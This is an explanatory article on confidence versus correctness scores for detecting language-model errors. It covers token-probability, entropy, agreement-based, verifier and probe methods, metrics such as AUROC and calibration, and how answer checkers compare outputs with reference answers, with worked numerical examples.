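# Confidence scores that need no correct answer and correctness scores that do: detecting language-model errors

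## What the two kinds of score are

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given a question, it nearly always produces an answer, and a wrong answer often reads as smoothly as a right one. An error detector is added software, sometimes just a formula, that gives each answer a number, which tends to be high for right answers and low for wrong ones. A company might use the number to decide whether to show an answer to a customer, pass it to a human reviewer or send the question to a larger model. The research has several names, including hallucination detection, failure prediction and uncertainty quantification. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, prefer "error detection" because "hallucination" means different things in different fields.

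A confidence score can be computed from what is available when the model answers, while a correctness score also requires the correct answer. Customers' questions don't come with correct answers, so correctness scores are used mostly in laboratory tests, where someone has prepared questions and answers in advance.

### Probabilities over the next token

A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. At each step it computes a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each logit and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials, so that the results add up to 1. The software picks either the most probable token (greedy decoding) or one drawn at random according to the probabilities (sampling), appends it to the text and repeats the step.

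Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, point out that uncertainty is harder to define for a language model than for an ordinary classifier. A classifier has a fixed list of labels and one distribution over them, while a language model produces a new distribution at every step. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the text before it, so three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 give 0.36. This is the probability that certain text comes next, not that the text is true, so a popular misconception can be a very probable continuation.

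Multiple-choice questions avoid much of the trouble. *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026), a study of when to hand a question from a small model to a large one, does not let the model write freely. It reads the logits of the valid answer letters at the next position and applies the softmax to those alone. This normalising raises the probability of each letter if the model has given some probability to other tokens. For example, if the raw probabilities of A, B, C and D are 0.425, 0.05, 0.02 and 0.005, they add up to 0.5, and normalising raises A to 0.85. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) therefore keeps two definitions of first-token confidence, and notes that neither measures the probability of the answer that a model reaches after writing out its reasoning.

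### Four terms and one example

The *observed prefix* is the prompt and everything the model has written up to the moment of scoring. Some detectors also use the probabilities behind that text, or the model's internal activations, which are the intermediate numbers the network computes. A *gold label* is the reference answer to a question, or the verdict of right or wrong that follows from it. A *confidence score* is a number that one can compute for an output without its gold label, though building the score often involves labels for *other* outputs. A *correctness score* comes from comparing the output with its gold label.

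The normalised probabilities above are 0.85 for A, 0.10 for B, 0.04 for C and 0.01 for D, so the model answers A. We can compute three candidate scores from them: the top probability, the margin between the top two options (0.85 − 0.10), and the probability of the gold option. The values below are for the case where A is correct and the case where B is.

| Number | A is correct | B is correct |
|---|---|---|
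| Top probability | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Top-two margin | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Probability of the gold option | 0.85 | 0.10 |

The model does the same computation in both columns. Only the answer key differs, so any formula that uses only the four probabilities gives both columns the same score. The right-hand column shows a *confident error*, which is a wrong answer with a high confidence score.

Papers call both kinds of score "confidence", which causes a good deal of confusion. *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* (Corbière, Thome and colleagues, 2019), a paper on image classifiers, calls the top probability the "maximum class probability" and the gold option's probability the "true class probability", and treats both as criteria of confidence. It also proves that if the true class probability exceeds 1/2, the classifier must be right, since no other option can have more.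 If it is below 1/K, where K is the number of options, the classifier must be wrong, since some other option must have more. With four options the lower limit is 0.25, so a true class probability of 0.85 means the answer is correct and 0.10 means it is wrong. Between the two limits, the answer could be either. A gold option at 0.40 is the top choice if the others have 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, but not if one of them has 0.45.

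Those guarantees hold because the score is computed using the correct answer. Corbière and colleagues also define a ratio, the gold option's probability divided by the top probability. It equals 1 for every correct prediction and is lower for every error (0.10/0.85, or about 0.12, in the example). The ratio separates correct predictions from errors perfectly, but this isn't error detection, because anyone who can compute it already knows whether the prediction is correct.

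Correctness scores still have legitimate uses. In *Overwhelmed by Choice*, Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026) studied why models do worse as the number of options grows from 5 to 160. They tracked the *gold margin*, which is the correct option's score minus the score of the strongest wrong option, with log-probabilities as the scores. In the example, it is about +2.14 if A is correct and −2.14 if B is. They found that the gold margin shrank as options were added, mainly because the correct option's score fell while the wrong options' scores stayed fairly stable. This helps explain what goes wrong, but the gold margin can't be used to detect errors in a running system, where nobody knows which option is correct. It is also easy to confuse with the top-two margin, because the two are identical on the same scale whenever the model is right.

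### Where labels enter

Saying that a method "uses labels" is ambiguous, because it can use them to score an output, fit the detector, set the detector's threshold or grade the detector. Only using labels to score an output makes the result a correctness score rather than a confidence score.

**Fitting** means training a detector on past examples. A *probe*, for instance, is a small classifier that learns to predict a property such as correctness from a model's activations. According to *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), ground truth is the most common source of training labels, but some methods take labels from another language model acting as judge, and others from the model's own repeated answers. P(IK), from Kadavath and colleagues (2022), belongs to the last group and predicts whether the model knows the answer to a question. A question counts as known when the sampled answers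 are correct, so producing the training labels still requires checking those answers.

Corbière and colleagues use labels to train a confidence score that needs none when scoring new images. Their extra network, ConfidNet, learns to predict the true class probability, which is a correctness score, on images whose class is known. On a new image, ConfidNet outputs its prediction without access to the class, so that prediction is a confidence score.

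**Setting the threshold** turns a score into a decision. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024) accepts a prediction if its score is at least a threshold δ and rejects it otherwise. *Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals* (2026) picks the threshold that gives the best F1 on labelled data (F1 combines the share of flagged items that are truly errors with the share of errors flagged). A threshold can also be set without labels, for example by sending the lowest-scoring tenth of answers to reviewers, but the number of errors in the other nine tenths is then unknown.

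**Grading** measures how well the detector works, and it is hard to do without labels. Tan and colleagues label each response by comparing it with a reference answer, but the detector sees only the question and the response. Errors in the labels become errors in the grade, because a confident correct answer with a wrong label looks the same as a confident error. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) found that exact-match scoring had marked "Hazell" wrong because the reference answer was "James Hazell". Another reference answer credited the tennis player Jimmy Connors with ten Grand Slam titles, when the model's answer of eight was correct. Fixing such cases raised measured accuracy by four points for one model and three for another.

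Using the same labels to fit a confidence score and to evaluate it weakens the result. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) combined seven signals, such as the level of agreement among sampled answers, into one score. This is a proper confidence score because it is computed without the reference answer for the item being scored. Of the 50 highest-scoring items, 47 were correct, compared with 62 of the full set of 100, which is a large gain. But the paper used the same 100 labels to fit and evaluate the score. Although cross-validation kept each item's own label out of the fit used to score it, the paper says that independent data must confirm the finding.

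### Label-free, reference-free, training-free

Papers advertise detectors with these three words as if they were interchangeable. They make different promises.

A method is "training-free" if nobody trained a detector for it. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026) uses "reference-free" for a method that doesn't compare the output with a supplied document or retrieved text, but instead infers unreliability from, for example, disagreement among answers. A detector that looks up a web page is therefore not reference-free, even if it uses no gold labels. "Label-free" is the vaguest of the three terms because writers rarely state which point it covers.

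"Training-free" and "label-free" are sometimes treated as the same thing. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026), for example, describes training-free methods as those "requiring no labeled data". Semantic entropy probes, however, are label-free but require training. They learn to predict how widely a model's sampled answers would differ in meaning, which can be measured without knowing whether any answer is correct. *PARALLAX* (2026) therefore lists them as label-free, while Kang and colleagues list them as requiring training, and both are right. The gold option's probability requires no training, but it can't be computed without the label.

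In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) describe a score based on the probabilities that a second model gives to the first model's answer. They call it "label-free" and "training-free", which is accurate for scoring and fitting, though they use labels to show that the score works. They also call it a "correctness signal" in the title, but in the terms used here it is a confidence score, because it needs no label for the output it scores. Any score that meets this condition is a confidence score, even if labels were used to build it.

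Disclosing a method's supervision is better than arguing over which adjective describes it. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (Dey, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) lists the supervision used to build each method and, in a separate column, the inputs the method needs when serving answers. The computer vision paper *Position* (2026) proposes a disclosure checklist for "label-free" claims, which includes whether anyone tuned settings on the evaluation data.

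### Finished and unfinished answers

The observed prefix grows as the model writes. A score for a finished answer can use the whole text, but a score for a partial answer can use only the text written so far, and it estimates whether the answer will turn out to be right.

Song, Li and Liu (2026), in *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability*, write this as the probability $P(y=1 \mid o_{1:t})$, where $y$ is 1 if the final answer is correct and $o_{1:t}$ is the set of observations up to point $t$ in the model's written reasoning. They call a method prefix-safe if it uses only those observations and parameters fitted beforehand. This rules out using future tokens and, in their setting, extra completed answers to the same question. The average token probability over the full answer can therefore serve as a confidence score only once the answer is complete.

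Eventual success also differs from being right so far. A model may make a mistake in line three and correct it in line nine, or reason soundly until it makes a mistake in the last line. Song and colleagues use the final verdict as a rough training label for every earlier prefix, and they say that locating the first wrong step would require separate labels for each step.

### AUROC and calibration

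One of the two measures that recur throughout this literature is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. Suppose three correct answers score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two wrong ones score 0.7 and 0.3. The correct answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of one correct and one wrong answer (the exception is 0.6 against 0.7), so AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means that every wrong answer scores below every correct one.

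AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so squaring all five leaves it at 0.83. This is why the choice between top probability and top-two margin often matters little. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) reports AUROCs on English questions of 0.736 for top probability and 0.734 for the margin with one model, and 0.615 and 0.600 with another.

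A score is calibrated if its values match how often the answers are right, so that answers scored 0.8, for example, are right 80% of the time. The usual summary, expected calibration error, sorts answers into bins by score and averages the gap between each bin's mean score and its accuracy, weighting each bin by its size. Suppose seven of ten answers scored 0.9 are right, a gap of 0.2, and six of ten answers scored 0.6 are right, a gap of zero. The expected calibration error is then 0.1. The top-two margin is on the wrong scale for calibration because two options at 0.5 each give a margin of zero, though a calibrated model would be right half the time.

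A well-calibrated model still makes confident errors. About 15 of every 100 answers it scores at 0.85 are wrong. Dey and colleagues give a case in which every answer scores 0.8, exactly 80% are right, and the rest all confuse minutes with hours. Calibration error is zero, and AUROC is 0.5 because right and wrong answers have the same score, even though anyone could predict the errors by looking for unit conversions.

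AUROC and calibration error can also rank the same pair of scores differently. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) compared the confidence that a model stated in words with the log-probabilities of its answer tokens. The log-probabilities had a slightly higher AUROC (0.76 against 0.74) but a worse calibration error (0.20 against 0.13). Poor calibration is easier to fix than poor ordering. As Dey and colleagues note, a strictly increasing adjustment changes a score's values without changing its AUROC, so labelled examples can be used to correct the values, while fixing a poor ordering requires a different score.

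## How a score is computed without the correct answer

Confidence scores differ mainly in what they need from the model. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang et al., 2026), a benchmark that runs 16 detectors on the same answers, sorts detectors into three groups. Black-box detectors use only text. Gray-box detectors also use token probabilities. White-box detectors use the model's hidden states (the vectors of activations at each token and layer) or its attention maps, which record how strongly each token draws on earlier ones. A company that rents access to a model on someone else's servers through a programming interface (API) gets the text, may also get token probabilities, and normally can't access the hidden states.

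Many formulas in this literature measure risk, so a high score means the answer is probably wrong. Reversing the sign turns the risk score into a confidence score without changing how well it separates right answers from wrong ones.

### Probabilities of the answer's tokens

The cheapest scores reuse the probabilities that the model computed while writing. Multiplying them gives the probability of the whole answer, which was 0.36 for the three tokens at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 in the earlier example. The product usually shrinks as tokens are added, so a long answer looks less certain than a short one with the same meaning. Perplexity corrects for length by averaging the logarithms first:

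$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_t$ is the $t$-th token of the answer, $y_{<t}$ is the tokens before it, and $T$ is the number of tokens in the answer. The three tokens give a perplexity of 1.41, and the lowest possible value is 1. If the answer were twice as long, with the same probabilities repeated, the product of the probabilities would fall to 0.13, but the perplexity would still be 1.41.

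Averaging can hide one doubtful token among many safe ones. *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2025), which describes a toolkit of confidence scores, mentions the probability of the least probable token as an alternative (0.5 in the example). It also mentions the geometric mean of the token probabilities (0.71), which carries the same information as perplexity but stays between 0 and 1.

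Entropy also takes account of the tokens that the model could have written but didn't. At one position it is

$$H = -\sum_{v} p(v)\log p(v),$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose the chosen token has probability 0.5. If a single rival has the other half, the entropy is 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If fifty rivals have 0.01 each, it is 2.65 nats. Perplexity would treat the two cases alike. An exact entropy needs the full distribution, which few APIs return, so in practice people compute it from the handful of tokens they get.

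The result also depends heavily on which tokens go into the average. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, had a 7-billion-parameter model answer 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, writing out its reasoning before giving a letter. The responses averaged 602 tokens, of which one was the answer. In a subsample of 2,560 responses, mean entropy was 0.2232 nats over the whole text, 0.2237 over everything except the answer, and 0.0536 at the answer letter. The average over the whole text therefore measures how predictable the prose was and contains almost no information about the answer.

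Scoring a free-text response requires first finding the answer within it. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker et al., 2024) defines the exact answer tokens as the tokens that, if altered, would change whether the response is correct. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", they are the tokens of "Hartford". In practice, a language model reads the question and response to extract the answer, and a simple search then locates its tokens.

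### The margin at the answer, and what an API leaves out

For multiple-choice questions, Bahuguna defines the answer-token margin as the log-probability of the letter the model wrote minus that of the most probable other letter. A margin of 10 nats means that the written letter was about 22,000 times as probable as that other letter. The answer-token margin differs slightly from the top-two margin because it is negative when random sampling picks a letter that isn't the most probable one.

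The API in that experiment returned only the five most probable tokens at each position, which might not include all the option letters. Suppose it returns A with a log-probability of about 0 (a probability of almost 1), B at −12, and three tokens that aren't option letters at −14, −15 and −16. C and D are missing, so neither can be above −16. B is the runner-up, and the margin is 12.

Now suppose A comes back with four tokens that aren't option letters, the lowest at −16. The runner-up could be at −16 or at −30, so we know only that the margin is at least 16. Such a value is called right-censored. Bahuguna records the 16 as a lower bound, because treating it as a measurement would understate the margin where the model is most certain. Of 12,672 responses, 12,344 had a measured margin and 261 had a censored one. The remaining 67 had none, nearly all because the software found no answer in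 the text.

Censored values also affect summaries of the margins. An earlier version of the paper left them out and gave a median margin of 20.52 nats for responses that disagreed with the model's most common answer. The current version includes them at their bounds and gives "at least" 20.48 nats. This is a lower limit because on some questions a censored value lies at or below the median, and its true value could be higher.

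If the API returns probabilities with the answer, computing any of these scores takes some arithmetic and doesn't require running the model again.

### Confidence stated in words or numbers

If only text is available, software can prompt the model for a confidence score. Li and colleagues trace the method to a 2022 paper by Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans on teaching models to express uncertainty in words. Li and colleagues' version sends the model a second query that contains the question and the proposed answer, and instructs it to reply with a single number between 0.0 and 1.0.

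Models don't always follow such instructions, so a parser has to extract the score from the reply. It first looks for a number near a word such as "confidence" or "certainty", and otherwise takes the last standalone number. It converts percentages and scores out of 10 or 100 to a scale from 0 to 1. If it finds no number, it records 0.5, so a failed reading looks the same as a reply of 0.5.

A model can also be asked to rate an answer in words. Bouchard and Chauhan describe a 2023 method by Jiuhai Chen and Jonas Mueller in which the model labels an answer incorrect, uncertain or correct, and the software records the label as 0, 0.5 or 1. With only three possible scores, many answers tie, which makes it harder to set a threshold.

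When a model is asked for its confidence, it generates the number as text, and no formula connects that number to the probabilities behind the original answer. The model can therefore write "0.95" about an answer to whose tokens it assigned low probabilities. Getting the number takes one short extra generation per answer, or a few more tokens if the first prompt already requests it.

### The probability of "correct"

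Kadavath and colleagues proposed P(True) in the same 2022 paper as P(IK). The model receives a question with a proposed answer, and the score is the probability it assigns to that answer being right.

Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, write out a version in which the verdict is YES or NO. At the position where the verdict belongs, let $Y$ be the total probability of all tokens that count as YES, and $N$ the total for those that count as NO. Then

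$$p(\text{YES}) = \frac{Y}{Y+N}.$$

If the various spellings of "yes" have a total probability of 0.72, those of "no" have 0.08, and unrelated tokens have 0.20, the score is 0.72/0.80, or 0.9. Reading the probability keeps more information than letting the model write its verdict. Answers with scores of 0.51 and 0.99 would most likely both produce the word YES, but the probabilities rank the second higher. Even so, in Gulati and Wunder's experiments, between 68% and 96% of the scores were within 0.02 of 0 or 1, depending on the model and dataset.

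A loose rule that counts any word starting with "no" as a verdict matches 765 tokens in the vocabulary of Gemma 3, one of the models tested, including "not" and "November". Gulati and Wunder compared this rule with exact matching and found almost no difference, because the verdict words themselves receive most of the probability at that position.

They also recomputed the score from only the 20 most probable tokens, as a customer of a commercial API would have to. Verdict tokens outside the 20 are left out of the totals, and the score is set to 0.5 if none remain. That happened for at most 7 of 4,883 answers in any one setting. The cut-off distorts $p(\text{YES})$ less than the answer-token margin because $p(\text{YES})$ is a ratio of probabilities. Lowering a NO token's probability from $e^{-16}$ to $e^{-30}$ barely changes the ratio but adds 14 nats to a margin.

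Li and colleagues use the words Correct and Incorrect. If they have no token probabilities, they fall back on the written verdict, which leaves only two possible scores. If they can't parse the verdict, their software reports an error instead of assigning a middle score.

The judge can be the model that generated the answer, as in both of these studies, or a different one. Either way, scoring requires another pass over the question and the finished answer. The score needs only the probabilities at one position, so it takes much less computation than generating a new answer.

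### Agreement among repeated answers

With sampling, the same model can give different answers to the same prompt. Several scores measure how much the answers vary, because a model whose answers keep changing has no settled answer. Li and colleagues draw five extra responses per question at a temperature of 1.0. Temperature is a number that divides the logits before the softmax, so higher temperatures spread probability over more tokens.

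Suppose a system asks a language model for the capital of Australia five times and gets "Canberra", "It's Canberra", "The capital is Canberra", "Sydney" and "Melbourne". The system will show the first answer to the user. The exact match rate is the share of the other four answers that are identical to the first. Here it is 0 out of 4, even though two of them also name Canberra. Exact matching therefore suits answers with one fixed form, such as a number or an option letter.

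Most alternatives compare meanings with a natural language inference (NLI) model, a separate, ready-made model that estimates whether one text entails another, contradicts it or does neither. To compute their non-contradiction probability, Bouchard and Chauhan run this model on the shown answer paired with each of the others, in both orders, and average the probabilities that the two answers don't contradict each other. If the contradiction probabilities are 0.02 for each of the two Canberra answers and 0.98 for both Sydney and Melbourne, the score is 0.5.

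**Semantic entropy** groups the answers by meaning and computes an entropy over the groups. Two answers share a group if the NLI model classifies each as entailing the other. Both directions are necessary because "Canberra, founded in 1913" entails "Canberra" but not the reverse. An answer with added detail can therefore end up in its own group even though it doesn't contradict the others. Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar presented semantic entropy at a conference in 2023, and Farquhar and colleagues published a paper on it in *Nature* in 2024.

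The five answers form groups of three, one and one. In the version Bouchard and Chauhan use, the probability of a group is its share of the answers, so the groups have 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The semantic entropy is

$$-(0.6\log 0.6 + 0.2\log 0.2 + 0.2\log 0.2) = 0.95 \text{ nats}.$$

The entropy would be 0 if all five answers agreed and $\log 5$, or 1.61, if all five differed. To get a confidence score between 0 and 1, Bouchard and Chauhan divide the entropy by this maximum and subtract the result from 1. Here the entropy is 0.95, so the score is 1 − 0.95/1.61 = 0.41.

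Semantic entropy and the confidence score describe the set of answers as a whole. If the system had been about to show "Sydney", they would still be 0.95 and 0.41, but the non-contradiction probability would fall because every other answer conflicts with Sydney. Li and colleagues leave the shown answer out of the set, so their score depends only on the extra samples.

Li and colleagues also weight each sample by its probability. Suppose the three Canberra answers have probabilities of 0.30, 0.10 and 0.05, Sydney has 0.04 and Melbourne has 0.01. Adding the probabilities in each group and dividing by the total of 0.50 gives weights of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, and the semantic entropy drops from 0.95 to 0.38. Counting answers requires only their text, but weighting them also requires their probabilities. This is why one paper classifies semantic entropy as a black-box method and another as a gray-box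 method.

A long answer may contain one false sentence among nine true ones, so SelfCheckGPT, which Potsawee Manakul, Adian Liusie and Mark Gales introduced in 2023, checks each sentence of the main response against the samples. In Li and colleagues' NLI version, the software averages each sentence's contradiction probability over the samples and uses the highest average as the risk score for the response. A response whose two sentences average 0.1 and 0.7 therefore has a risk of 0.7. If the response is only an option letter, the software first replaces it with the text of the option, because the NLI model can't detect a contradiction from a letter alone.

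Some scores use repeated samples without comparing their wording. LN-Entropy, as Li and colleagues compute it, averages the negative log-likelihood of the samples, so it can be high even if they all give the same answer in unusual language. EigenScore, a white-box method, averages each sample's hidden states into one vector, then measures how widely the vectors spread, using the average logarithm of the singular values of their covariance matrix.

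All of these methods take a lot of computation. To produce five samples, the language model has to write five more answers, which can be long if each includes reasoning. Grouping five answers by meaning then takes up to 20 runs of the NLI model (ten pairs, each in two directions), though that model is usually small.

### A second model's surprise

In Gorbett and Jana's method, one model writes a response as usual, and a second model, the verifier, is used to assess it. The verifier processes the question and the response in a single forward pass, without generating any text. This pass produces a probability distribution at every position of the response.

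Cross-model perplexity applies the perplexity formula above to the first model's answer, but uses the verifier's probabilities instead of the first model's. If the verifier gives the two tokens of an answer probabilities of 0.5 and 0.02, the cross-model perplexity is $1/\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.02}$, or 10. Cross-model entropy is the average entropy of the verifier's distributions at the same positions. The entropy at each position does not depend on which token the first model wrote there.

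A verifier's perplexity on an answer can be high while its entropy is low. For example, an answer might date the entry of the United States into the Second World War to 1942, with the year as a single token. A verifier that gives 0.95 to 1941, 0.03 to 1942 and 0.02 to another year has a perplexity of 33 on that token and an entropy of 0.23 nats, because it puts most of its probability on a year other than the one in the answer. A verifier that spreads its probability evenly over ten years, including 1942, has a lower perplexity, 10, but a higher entropy, 2.3 nats. High perplexity is therefore the better sign that the verifier favours a different answer, and high entropy is the better sign that it favours none.

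Both scores use only the first model's text, so the first model can be closed. The operator needs the verifier's probabilities for text the verifier didn't write, which in practice usually means running an open model. The pass over the finished answer takes far less time than generating one, because the verifier can process all the tokens at once.

### Probes on hidden states and attention heads

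All the scores so far follow a fixed recipe. A probe has to learn its recipe from examples, and Orgad and colleagues set out the usual procedure. They put questions with known answers to a model, compare each response with the reference answer and label it 1 if it is correct or 0 if it isn't. They then record the hidden state $h_{l,t}$ at layer $l$ and token $t$ and train a linear classifier to predict the label. In the common form, logistic regression, the score is

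$$s = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h_{l,t}+b)}},$$

where training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. For a new response, the software records the hidden state and applies the formula. It needs no reference answer at that point, and the added cost is close to nothing if the system already keeps the activations.

Before fitting the probe, researchers choose a layer and a token. Orgad and colleagues pick the layer by how well the probe performs on a held-out set of labelled responses. For the token, they try the last token of the prompt, the last tokens of the response and the exact answer tokens. A probe on the last prompt token can only estimate whether the model is likely to answer correctly, because the model hasn't generated anything yet. If the model answers the same prompt correctly once and incorrectly the next time, both answers get the same score.

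Gulati and Wunder take the activations from a judging pass instead. The model reads the prompt that asks for a YES or NO on a finished answer, and the software records the output of every attention head at the last position. Attention heads are the parallel units in each layer that gather information from earlier tokens. Using the full output of thousands of heads would give far more numbers per answer than there are training examples, so for each head the software finds the direction along which right and wrong answers lie furthest apart relative to the spread within each group, and computes the AUROC along it.

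Gulati and Wunder keep the 32 heads with the best separation, which leaves 4,096 to 8,192 numbers per answer. A neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units turns these numbers into a score. Because the result of training depends on the random starting point, they train five networks and average their outputs. They fit each probe on 6,853 to 7,473 labelled answers from the same model and dataset.

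A probe trained on correctness labels may still detect something other than correctness. For example, if wrong answers are longer, the probe could learn to recognise length. To control for this, Gulati and Wunder built a version that uses linear regression to predict the activations from seven surface features, such as the number of words and digits, and trains the probe only on what the regression leaves unexplained. The probe may still have learned to detect the judging model's verdict rather than whether the answer is correct, because the two usually coincide.

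Some methods train on hidden states with little or no information about correctness. Contrast-consistent search (CCS), from a 2022 paper by Collin Burns and colleagues, uses pairs of opposite statements, for instance that an answer is true and that it is false. For the probe's outputs $p_0$ and $p_1$ on a pair, it minimises the average of

$$\min(p_0,p_1)^2 + \big(p_0-(1-p_1)\big)^2.$$

The second term is small if the two probabilities add up to 1, and the first rules out the trivial solution of 0.5 for everything. Outputs of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, as do outputs of 0.1 and 0.9. Training can therefore find a direction that divides the statements into two groups without identifying which group is true. Li and colleagues use labelled examples only to identify the true group.

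### Which scores work on an unfinished answer

Each term of perplexity and entropy depends only on the text so far, so a system can keep a running average and check it partway through a response, for example at token 50 of 600. The two cross-model scores can also be tracked this way, but the verifier then has to run alongside the first model. The answer-token margin can't be computed until the answer letter appears, which is near the end of a response that reasons first.

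A probe can score any token whose hidden state the system has recorded, including the last token of the prompt. But if the probe was trained only on the last tokens of finished answers, there is no reason to trust its scores partway through an answer, so it also needs training examples from partial answers. Gulati and Wunder's probe needs the finished answer because the judging prompt includes it.

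In the forms described here, stated confidence and P(True) also need a finished answer. A system could pause and ask whether the reasoning is right so far, but that is a different question and requires another query at each pause.

Agreement scores need extra generations, which normally have to finish before their answers can be compared. These generations can start from a partial response. Bahuguna describes a 2026 method by Iwase and colleagues that cuts a line of reasoning short, has the model write the rest again and checks whether it reaches the same answer. Such a score isn't prefix-safe in Song and colleagues' sense.

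### Labels used before serving

A method's name doesn't always indicate which labels were used to build it. In their overview table, for example, Li and colleagues describe the original, label-free form of semantic entropy probes, but in their implementation they train the probe on answers marked correct or hallucinated. They also list the detector MIND as unsupervised, but their implementation uses correctness labels because the original way of producing training labels was specific to one setting.

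HaloScope is meant to learn from unlabelled responses by giving them provisional labels based on where their hidden states lie. But Li and colleagues' version uses real labels to choose how many dimensions to use, which end of the scale means "wrong", and which of 17 cut-offs produces the provisional labels.

Combining scores can also involve labels. Bouchard and Chauhan take a weighted average of several label-free scores and let users tune the weights on their own graded responses. Tuning makes the combined score a fitted detector. The NLI models used for the agreement scores were also trained on human labels, but those labels show whether one sentence follows from another, not whether an answer is correct.

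Bahuguna's mean token entropy can be computed without labels, but the threshold for trusting the first few samples was chosen with them. Of 40 candidates, it was the one that gave the highest accuracy on the same questions used for the evaluation. Gulati and Wunder avoid using labels to set a threshold by sending a fixed share of answers to review. In the table, "ranking only" means that the study compared the order of the scores and never set a threshold.

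| Score | Version | Correctness labels for fitting | Correctness labels for a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Li and colleagues | None | Ranking only |
| Mean token entropy | Bahuguna | None | Yes |
| Answer-token margin | Bahuguna | None | No decision rule built |
| Stated confidence | Li and colleagues | None | Ranking only |
| $p(\text{YES})$ | Gulati and Wunder | None | None (fixed share) |
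| Semantic entropy | Li and colleagues | None | Ranking only |
| Cross-model perplexity and entropy | Gorbett and Jana | None | None (range of fixed shares) |
| CCS | Li and colleagues | Only to settle the direction | Ranking only |
| HaloScope | Li and colleagues | To choose settings and provisional labels | Ranking only |
| Semantic entropy probe, MIND | Li and colleagues | Yes | Ranking only |
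| Linear probe | Orgad and colleagues | Yes, and to choose the layer | Ranking only |
| Attention-head probe | Gulati and Wunder | Yes, thousands | None (fixed share) |

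## How a score is computed from the correct answer, and how it grades detectors

A correctness score depends on the rule for comparing an answer with its reference. The rule can be as simple as checking whether the two strings are identical, but even simple rules score some answers incorrectly.

### Exact match and equivalence

Exact match counts an answer as correct if it is the same string as the reference answer. Software usually tidies both strings first, and how it does so affects which answers match. Gulati and Wunder tidy answers differently for two sets of mathematics problems. For GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, they read both answers as numbers, so 64, 64.0 and 64.00 all match. For MATH, a set of competition problems with answers in the typesetting language LaTeX, they standardise the notation and then compare strings. Different ways of typesetting one half as a fraction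 match, but a model that answers 0.5 gets no credit if the reference answer is 1/2.

Rules like these usually err by rejecting correct answers. *TinyV* (2025) gives examples such as "f(x)=2x" when the reference has spaces in it, and an interval that ends in ∞ when the reference ends in +∞. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of the automatic checkers that supply rewards when developers train language models. In one of those studies, rule-based checkers had a precision of at least 0.99 on mathematics, so nearly everything they accepted was correct. But their average recall was 0.86 to 0.93, so they rejected 7% to 14% of the correct answers. On general science questions, recall fell to between 0.35 and 0.58. A checker's settings also affect how many correct answers it rejects. In one audit, four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between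 53.8% and 95.2% of rewrites that were mathematically identical to the reference. The audit also found a checker that accepted answers off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or more.

Some of these error rates depend on another model's verdict. In *General-Reasoner* (2025), Gemini 2.0 Flash judged 50,000 answers correct. A rule-based checker agreed on only 22.2% of them, while a model trained for checking agreed on 78.7%. The rule-based checker was far stricter than Gemini, but Gemini may not have been right every time.

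Longer answers need a looser comparison. Some researchers measure word overlap, and others compare embeddings, vectors that represent a text's meaning. Both methods produce a number, and researchers need a threshold to turn it into right or wrong. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) lists the thresholds in use. The 2023 paper on semantic entropy, for instance, used a threshold of 0.5 with ROUGE-L. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, then computes an F1 score from the fraction of each text that the sequence makes up.

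Suppose the reference is "The capital is Canberra". The answer "The capital is Sydney" shares three of its four words with the reference and scores 0.75. The answer "Canberra" scores only 0.4, because its one word matches but covers a quarter of the reference. A threshold of 0.5 therefore counts the wrong answer as correct and the right one as incorrect. No threshold can accept the right answer and reject the wrong one, because the wrong one scores higher.

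Whether two answers are equivalent can also depend on what the question assumes. For example, 3.14 may or may not be acceptable when the reference answer is π. *AutoVerifier* (2026) turns a checker's recurring mistakes into editable comparison rules and leaves cases that need judgement to a language model. It reports 93.05% average accuracy on four benchmarks, so about one verdict in fourteen is still wrong.

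### A judge model with the reference answer

A language model can also make the whole comparison. Adding the reference answer to the prompt for P(True) makes the result a correctness score, and the judge then usually compares two answers instead of solving the problem. In *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), the judge receives the question, the reference answer, the model's extracted answer, and an instruction saying it need not answer the question itself.

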